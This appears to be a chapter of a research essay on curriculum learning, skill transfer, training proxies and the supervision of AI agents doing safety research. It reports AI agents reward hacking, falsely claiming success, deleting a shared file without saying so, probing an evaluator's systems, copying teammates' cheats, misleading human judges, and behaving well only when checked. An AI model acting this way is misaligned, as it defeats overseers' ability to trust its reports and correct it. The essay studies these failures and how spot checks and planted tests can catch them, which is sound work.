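Teachers usually set easy exercises before hard ones. Machine-learning researchers call such a sequence a curriculum. It is a form of shaping, not scaffolding.

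An easy task can teach a learner what to pay attention to. In 1952, the psychologist Douglas Lawrence trained rats to tell two shades of grey apart. Rats that started with very different shades and then moved on to similar ones ended up better at the harder task than rats that had practised only with the similar shades.

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) found a similar benefit in a neural network that learned to recognise shapes. The network did better on triangles, rectangles and ellipses of all proportions if it first practised on equilateral triangles, squares and circles. But *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2021) compared thousands of orderings of training images and found that a random order usually worked as well as any other. Starting with easy images helped mainly when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

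Weak supervisors provide wrong labels, which may be why Anthropic's automated researchers did well by starting with the labels their weak supervisor was most confident about. But that method ordered examples by how reliable the labels were likely to be, not by how difficult the examples were for the student.

### How far a skill carries in people

In psychology, "transfer" is the effect of practising one task on performance at another. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. The participants' estimates became much more accurate, but they improved less on larger rectangles and on other shapes. Thorndike concluded that practice carries over only to the extent that the two tasks share elements.

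People may not notice that two tasks have the same solution. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, so the doctor has to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about 10% of people found this solution unaided. Others first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. About 30% of them solved the puzzle, and about 75% did so once the experimenters mentioned that the story might help. Many readers could use the general's method but didn't see that it applied until they got the hint. The experimenters could give the hint because they knew which story fitted.

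Transfer to very different tasks is rarer still. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from studies of working-memory training. The training improved people's performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning, reading or arithmetic more than training on something else did.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, attribute much of the long dispute about transfer to researchers comparing unlike cases. They list nine ways in which a new task can differ from the practised one, such as subject, purpose and time since practice. A skill might transfer across one kind of change but not another. The same caution applies to models, for which most of the evidence concerns only the change from easy problems to harder ones.

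### From easy problems to hard ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues asked how a model could improve on problems too hard for its supervisors. They used MATH, a set of competition problems that people had sorted into five levels of difficulty. They supplied questions, solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only questions for levels 4 and 5.

They wanted the ability to mark solutions, as well as the ability to solve problems, to carry over from easy problems to hard ones. They trained an evaluator, a reward model that scores a solution step by step, on the easy problems, then had it score attempts at the hard ones. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test and reached 52.5% when the evaluator's scores were used to choose among them. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% after reinforcement learning with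 the evaluator's scores as the reward. The test mixes all five difficulty levels, so these are not scores on hard problems alone, and models have since become far better at such problems. The lasting finding is that an evaluator can be useful on problems harder than any it has seen marked. This may be because many hard problems have more steps than easy ones, but the steps are of familiar kinds.

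Other researchers at the time disagreed about how well models themselves carry skills from easy problems to hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy questions worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that such results depended on people's ideas of what is difficult. They measured difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions, using the simplest form of item response theory:

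$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is a question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is 2 units higher is right 88% of the time. The researchers estimated both together from which models answered which questions correctly.

They then sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. The model improved most on the neighbouring groups. The improvement shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. This happened in both directions, so training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones. Seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern, although on one set of school mathematics questions the improvement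 carried over moderately for the Qwen models and very little for the Llama models.

People's ideas of difficulty did not reliably predict difficulty for models. On the school mathematics questions, the number of solution steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models, but on MATH the correlation was −0.08. Some problems that an experiment labeled "hard" may therefore have been fairly easy for the model, which would make transfer look better than it was.

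The experiment has two weaknesses. A tenth of the smallest set is only about 76 questions, and a model may not learn much from so few. That could explain why the gains were small, though not why they shrank with distance. Kordi and colleagues also used only imitation, which seems to transfer worst. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that models trained on simpler versions of a procedure improved on more complex versions with every method tested except plain imitation, and that GRPO worked best.

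*MetaLint* (2025), a paper on code review, also found that the training method mattered. The researchers trained models to spot easily detected violations of coding rules, then tested them on harder rules. Imitation alone made one model worse on the hard rules and another slightly better. They concluded that imitation was still needed to teach the answer format, but that the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones, was what encouraged transfer.

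So models can apply a skill to somewhat harder tasks than those they trained on, particularly after reinforcement learning. They may handle other kinds of change much less well. In the procedures study, when only the representation of a procedure changed, as one might turn a written recipe into a flow chart, most training had almost no effect on performance with the new version or made it worse. Substantial transfer required a two-stage curriculum.

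### Two meanings of "hard"

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers to the hard problems. Sun and colleagues, for example, had the answers for levels 4 and 5 but kept them out of training. But people also call a task hard when nobody can tell whether the result is right.

A recent result in computer science was extremely difficult to find but possible to check. The problem known as 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, stated that there is some $c > 0$ for which every algorithm needs about $2^{cn}$ steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

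$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

For large enough $n$, this exponent is smaller than $cn$ however small $c$ is.

The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Two days later, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then, other researchers had posted simpler proofs.

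Expert opinion would have been a poor way to grade this task. Researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis, and a reward model trained on their judgements might well have scored a refutation as implausible. Running the algorithm would not have tested it either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That is far more than any computer could store, so only a proof could show that the algorithm does better on large enough inputs.

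A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still had to judge whether the statement meant what its authors intended. That is a much smaller job than following the whole proof. Szeider also checked this and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Another task is to judge whether the ten studies in the sixty-page argument are enough to show that a new AI system is safe. A competent student could write a plausible answer in an afternoon, but no program could mark it. Bowkis and colleagues say this is because developers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to measure something else, such as the system's answers to honesty tests or the behaviour of a weaker model, and then somebody has to judge how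 much that reveals about the system's safety.

Some mistakes in such research would be easy to fix if anyone noticed them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the system under test can see the file's name, it may realise it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a human reviewer might not think to check the name, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

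The safety question can't be placed on Kordi and colleagues' scale, because they calculated a question's difficulty from how many models had answered it correctly, and nobody can mark answers to the safety question. For the same reason, a curve showing how transfer declines as problems get harder can't be extended to tasks like this one.

### Training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is the one developers care about, from a training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to train on. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests. Developers can grade the predictions by running the tests.

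One reason to expect some transfer is that a model that predicts the outcomes well may have had to learn what makes models behave honestly or dishonestly, which would help it design an experiment. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model will have learned to predict unreliable tests.

A proxy can even reward the mistake developers want to eliminate. Suppose a model practises on the safety argument by reading the ten studies and predicting the result of an eleventh. If the eleventh relies on the same mistaken framework, a model that has never questioned the framework will predict its result correctly. To learn about the flaw, the model would have to predict the results of studies based on other frameworks, but a supervisor who had missed the shared assumption would have no reason to choose those.

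Bowkis and colleagues' central objection is that developers can't measure whether a skill has transferred to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. They could ask human judges to mark the model's work before and after training on the proxy, but the marks may mislead them. Let $s$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct and $e$ the amount by which the judges' marks overstate it. The apparent improvement is

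$$(s_1 + e_1) - (s_0 + e_0) = (s_1 - s_0) + (e_1 - e_0)$$

where 0 stands for before training and 1 for after. If the judges overstate the model's performance by the same amount both times, their errors cancel out and the measured improvement is correct. But suppose 40% of the answers are correct both before and after training, while the judges accept 50% before and 65% after because the model now writes more convincingly. The developers will see an improvement of 15 percentage points that did not happen.

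Training only on a proxy that a program checks has an advantage over training on judges' approval, because it doesn't directly reward answers that fool the judges. The model may still become more fluent or learn to present its reasoning better, which may make its wrong answers harder for judges to reject.

Another risk is that a proxy works during training but fails when people use the model on new material. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about this, because developers can keep training the model on that material.

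### Two ways to validate a proxy

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. The first is to understand generalisation well enough to predict how training on a given proxy will affect the true task. Experiments like Kordi and colleagues' would help, but the predictions would have to be reliable without a final test on the true task, and researchers don't yet have a theory that allows this.

Alternatively, developers could get better at evaluating the true task, for instance with debate. They could then train on the true task directly, but using a proxy could require far fewer debates. About 400 judged answers are enough to estimate a model's success rate to within 5 percentage points, whereas training may require many thousands. Developers could therefore train on the proxy and use debates only to check whether the skill had transferred. This would work only if the debates produced reliable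 verdicts.

Both approaches need test cases in which somebody knows the answer but the supervisors don't. Laypeople could choose a proxy and train a model on it, and specialists would then grade the model on the true task. Researchers could see which proxies worked and whether the laypeople could tell which ones did.

Recently settled research problems could serve the same purpose. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers would have more problems to choose from if they used older, weaker models, because more results have appeared since those models' training data was collected. But a proxy that works for a weak model may not work for a stronger one, which might find a different way to do well on it.

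Such test cases could also show whether transfer declines gradually as tasks become harder to check. Researchers could sort tasks into ten groups by how often laypeople's verdicts agreed with specialists', train a model on the group with the most agreement, and have specialists mark its answers on the other nine. This would adapt Kordi and colleagues' experiment on difficulty to checkability. If transfer fell steadily as agreement fell, developers would have some basis for guessing how well a model would do on tasks that even specialists can't judge reliably. If transfer held up, they would have more reason for optimism about those tasks, though they would still be guessing.

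### Whether broad training will be enough

Some people hope that developers won't have to choose proxies so carefully, because a model trained on a wide enough range of tasks, most of them checkable, may acquire general good judgement that also works on tasks nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the general idea. They don't count models' writing skill as evidence for it, because people can grade writing.

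OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives the hope some support. OpenAI trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. All three then had the same further training on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, none of it on safety. As this training went on, the models scored better on all but one of the tests of their behaviour in conversation, which covered things like deception and harmful advice. The exception was a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail.

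The improvement is hard to interpret because another AI model graded some of these tests, so the scores may contain consistent errors. A model that gets better at reasoning may also get better at working out what a test measures. Still, this is one case where training on checkable tasks was followed by better scores on something else.

The documents themselves had less effect on tests that resembled them less. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the version trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst. In conversation, those two versions scored about the same on most tests. When the models worked as agents, all three versions were indistinguishable on average.

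Anthropic has seen something similar with the Claude models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In "Teaching Claude Why", the benefit of training on dilemmas like those in the test also did not carry over to separate audits.

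Lindsey's report concerns a model's values and habits, while the hope is mostly about skill, so the report doesn't refute it. A model could become excellent at spotting shared assumptions by practising on checkable problems. But to review a safety argument, it must also report what it finds even when the supervisor would have been satisfied with less, and Anthropic has found that kind of behaviour difficult to instil across contexts.

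Making the training broader doesn't necessarily help with this. Imagine that a model could learn either of two rules. Under rule $T$ it gives the answer that is true, and under rule $J$ it gives the answer that its judges would accept. If training simply favours rules that fit the data $D$, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(J \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid J)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(J)}$$

On a task with a reliable check, the true answer and the acceptable answer are the same, so both rules fit equally well and the first fraction on the right is 1. A million such tasks, whatever their subjects, would leave the odds unchanged. The model's behaviour on an uncheckable task would then depend on which rule it initially favoured. The two identically fine-tuned models in Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) ended up with different values for much the same reason.

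The starting odds might favour $T$. A model trained only against proof checkers and unit tests hasn't needed to learn what people will accept, and looking for the truth may be the simpler rule. But developers also train their models on human ratings. Whenever the raters are consistently wrong, $J$ scores higher than $T$, and the odds move towards $J$.

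## Learners that exploit the help, and when supervision can be relaxed

A model that learns what its judges will accept, whether or not it is true, resembles a pupil who gets answers out of teaching software without doing the mathematics. Researchers call what the pupil does "gaming the system". Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of it to 1973, when pupils used tutoring programs on teletypes. Some researchers earlier called it "sleazing", a term they took from a high-school student.

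### Pupils who game the tutor

Cognitive Tutor, the program from the experiments on adaptive fading, gave hints in stages, and a pupil who kept asking eventually got the answer. Some pupils clicked through the hints without reading them. Others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepted a number.

Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004), in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who were using the tutoring program to learn to draw scatterplots. Two observers watched each pupil for 20 seconds at a time, in an order set beforehand so that dramatic behaviour would not attract their attention. They watched from the corner of an eye while appearing to look at someone else. The pupils took a test before and after using the program.

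Pupils spent only 3% of their time gaming, compared with 11% chatting about other things, and observers saw 24% of them gaming at least once. Yet gaming was the only off-task behaviour clearly related to scores on the final test. Its correlation with those scores was −0.38, slightly stronger than the correlation of 0.32 between the first and final tests. The correlation was −0.19 for chatting and −0.08 for doing nothing. Lost time is unlikely to explain the difference, since pupils spent nearly four times as long chatting as gaming.

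Pupils who gamed the program also tended to know less at the start. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues compared the eight most frequent gamers with 24 pupils who had scored just as badly on the first test but never gamed. The gamers averaged 44% on the final test and the non-gamers 68%. A difference that large would turn up about one time in ten even if gaming had no effect.

The percentages rest on few sightings of gaming. Observers saw it in 3% of their 563 observations, or about 17, and they saw 17 different pupils gaming. They probably caught most of these pupils only once, so a single observation could decide whether a pupil counted as a frequent gamer. The study also can't show whether pupils learned little because they gamed or gamed because they were already lost.

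Baker and colleagues suggest that pupils may game on the steps they find hardest, and so skip the practice they most need. Another possibility is that these pupils care more about finishing the exercises than learning from them. Boredom is a less likely explanation, because pupils who gamed often spent no more time than their classmates on other distractions.

Researchers later trained programs to detect gaming from the software's logs. This gave them far more data, but it is not always clear what the programs detect. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (Huang, Dang and colleagues) applied an established detector to experiments with an algebra tutor and found no association between the gaming it detected and how much pupils learned. *Detection and Analysis of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in ITS* (2006) had already noted that gaming harms some pupils and not others. A pupil who clicks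 straight through to the answer may want to copy it or to study it as a worked example, and the clicks look much the same either way.

Designers first tried to make gaming harder, for instance by adding a delay before each new hint. Baker and colleagues warned that this could start an arms race and hinder the majority who used hints properly. Other programs told pupils when they appeared to be gaming, or set extra exercises on the material they had skipped. Baker, Walonoski and colleagues (2008) report in *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* that such responses reduced gaming and improved the gamers' learning, at least over a week or so.

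### How training produces reward hacking

From the outside, reward hacking looks much like a pupil gaming a tutoring program. A model may write the expected answers to a programming test into its code without solving the problem, just as a pupil may type numbers until one works. But the pupil chooses to do this, knows where the answer came from, and can stop when someone objects. A model needs no motive to start reward hacking, because training strengthens whatever scored well, including any error the grader missed.

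A small calculation shows what this does to the errors. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 40% contain an obvious error and 10% contain a subtle one. The marker accepts every right answer, 5% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones. In a simple form of training, the developer keeps only the accepted answers, trains the model to produce answers in the same proportions, and repeats the process:

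| Stage | Right | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors the marker catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 78% |
| After one round | 82% | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 86% | 0.2% | 14% | 11% |

Training has cut wrong answers from 50% to 14%. But subtle errors are more common than at the start, and the marker now misses eight errors in nine. It accepts 98% of the answers when only 86% are right. More rounds would barely help, because almost all the remaining errors are of the kind the marker misses.

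Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, so the mistakes left in their work also tend to be ones reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback optimises AI research for approval more strongly, and they expect the errors to get harder to spot as training continues.

An exam usually exposes pupils who game a tutor, because it has no hints to click through. But a test exposes a reward-hacking model only if somebody grades it more accurately than they graded the training tasks. Models that are good at research can also hack research scores, as the automated researchers did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

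### More convincing without being more correct

An earlier study also led by Jiaxin Wen, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes them better at fooling people. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs tended to try only a few simple ones.

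The researchers then paid people to judge answers from before and after this training, without telling them which were which. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The training raised their approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the question task and by 14.3 points for programs, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The judges also accepted more of the wrong answers, with the share rising from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the question task.

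The judges' comments gave some idea of how this happened. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent evidence for its wrong answers. The other model wrote less readable programs, which passed every test the judges thought of but failed on other inputs.

However, these results may be largely an artefact. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in products.

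The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how strong the effect is. Kenton and colleagues' later experiment on mathematics problems is better evidence that the effect occurs, but their model learned to fool a judge that was another model, not a person.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the results of its safety tests. One test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios.

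Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. These are some of the rates:

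| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, which suggests that developers can greatly reduce reward hacking.

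The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view from tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, and that the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that a model's training matters as well as its ability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, such as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates count only the attempts that AISI's monitoring program detected, and they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different.

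Even the lowest rate in the table leaves a supervisor with work to do. If an agent cheated on 0.8% of ordinary tasks too, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

The rate can also change with the task. Bowkis and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases on similar tasks. A supervisor who can't do a task may not know that it is impossible.

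### Withdrawing help and withdrawing oversight

Transfer of responsibility, the last of the three characteristics of scaffolding, can involve withdrawing help, such as hints and partial solutions, or withdrawing oversight, so that nobody watches the work or checks the result. A teacher can withdraw one without the other. A driving examiner gives no help but watches everything the candidate does. A night watchman may have detailed instructions but nobody to check whether he follows them.

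A supervisor can test whether a model is competent by withdrawing hints and seeing whether it still solves the problems. Withdrawing oversight requires competence too, but it also assumes that the model will behave the same way when nobody is checking.

Good results under supervision are weak evidence for this assumption. Let $q$ be the probability that a model cheats on a task while someone is watching. The chance that it completes $n$ such tasks without cheating is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. After 1,000 tasks without cheating, a supervisor can be fairly confident that the model cheats less than 0.3% of the time while watched. This limit doesn't apply to unwatched tasks, because a model that behaves well only when it expects a check would have the same record as one that always behaves well.

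Baker recalls a colleague asking him why pupils' gaming of tutoring software was worth studying, since those who gamed her program in the laboratory stopped when she told them to. In classrooms, pupils typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away, whereas she had seen how they behave with a researcher sitting nearby.

For a model, the difference between supervised and unsupervised work may have nothing to do with being watched. Unsupervised work is likely to include situations that the tests left out. The most persistent cheating AISI describes came in a test that AISI had set up wrongly, making the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

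Other agents can also lead a model to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no cheats on display, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not.

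A developer who tested these agents one at a time would have seen good results and badly misjudged how they would behave as a team. Training did not cause the change, because the agents had only read each other's work. They presumably had the habit of copying a shortcut from the start, but the individual tests did not reveal it.

Teachers can usually ignore the difference between help and oversight. A child who can build the pyramid alone has no reason to build a worse one after the tutor leaves the room. A pupil who can do algebra but doesn't bother when alone mainly harms themselves, and the next teacher or examiner is likely to notice. Teachers were once pupils themselves, so they have a fair idea of what children do when left alone. In exams, where pupils could gain by cheating, invigilators watch the best pupils as closely as the worst, however good their records.

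### Responsibility in stages

Hospitals do let junior doctors work unsupervised, based largely on how they performed under supervision. If this is reasonable, supervised results must be stronger evidence than the argument above implies.

Medical schools and hospitals give trainees responsibility gradually. In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's work into "entrustable professional activities", which supervisors hand over one at a time. In the scheme that grew out of this, a trainee first observes an activity, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with one close by, then alone, and finally supervises others. A trainee might examine patients alone but still need someone present for a difficult procedure.

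Some evidence suggests that behaviour in training predicts behaviour afterwards. Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 American doctors whom medical boards had disciplined with 469 who had not been disciplined. The disciplined doctors had about three times the odds of having behaved unprofessionally at medical school. But most of them had no such problems on record, so the prediction was unreliable.

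Qualified staff also act differently when someone is watching. Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic sensors to count how often hospital staff cleaned their hands. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor about three times as often as those out of sight. They all knew how to clean their hands, so more training would not have closed the gap.

Medicine's gradual approach works tolerably well because it has other safeguards, and AI developers could easily copy some of them. A developer can hand over one kind of task at a time, give a model permission to read files before permission to delete them, and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. Withdrawing a model's permission is also simpler than demoting a doctor.

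Spot checks have a counterpart too. Suppose an agent cheats on 10 of 1,000 tasks and a reviewer examines a random 30% of them. If the reviewer recognises every cheat, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

If the reviewer recognises only one cheat in ten, the chance falls to about 26%. The checks must also be unpredictable, or a good result will show only how the model behaves on tasks that somebody checks.

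A supervisor can plant opportunities to cheat instead of relying on a reviewer to notice cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into a set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A developer can run thousands of these tests on identical copies of a model, which no hospital could do with a trainee. But planted shortcuts, like planted errors, cover only what people think of, and a model may recognise the test.

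Trainee doctors are supposed to admit mistakes and call for help when a case is beyond their ability. Kennedy and colleagues (2008) found that supervisors deciding whether to trust a trainee considered truthfulness and awareness of limits alongside skill. The supervisors sometimes examined the patient again to check the trainee's account. Honesty about mistakes and limits is a much weaker safeguard in current models. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often omitted the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

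Supervising doctors can usually do the procedure themselves, and they find out fairly soon if a patient gets worse. A developer has similar advantages when a model writes code that either runs or crashes. But with the sixty-page safety argument, the supervisor may know less than the model, and a bad review doesn't become apparent soon afterward.

The hospital also employs the same person it trained, and it has seen many earlier trainees make the same transition. Developers replace a model every few months, and the new one may behave differently. A doctor who abuses the hospital's trust can lose their licence. A model has no career to lose, although the company that runs it can be liable for what it does. Doctors also mostly make mistakes one at a time, whereas every copy of a model has the same weakness, so one misplaced decision to trust it affects all its work at once.

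Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to extend graded autonomy to AI safety research. People would first confirm that a set of agents was not pursuing hidden aims, then use those agents to help assess the next generation, and give each generation more of the work. People would start out choosing the research questions and putting the evidence together, but the agents would later do most of this, and people would judge the results much as a funding body judges the results of a grant.

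This resembles the last stage of medical training, when a doctor begins to supervise others, but a hospital gives a trainee more independence because it has watched the trainee do well at work it understands. In this plan, people would also hand over more because the research had become too extensive or difficult for them to follow. Each generation's good record would then depend more and more on the judgement of the one before it, and an error that people missed in the first assessment could affect all the later ones.
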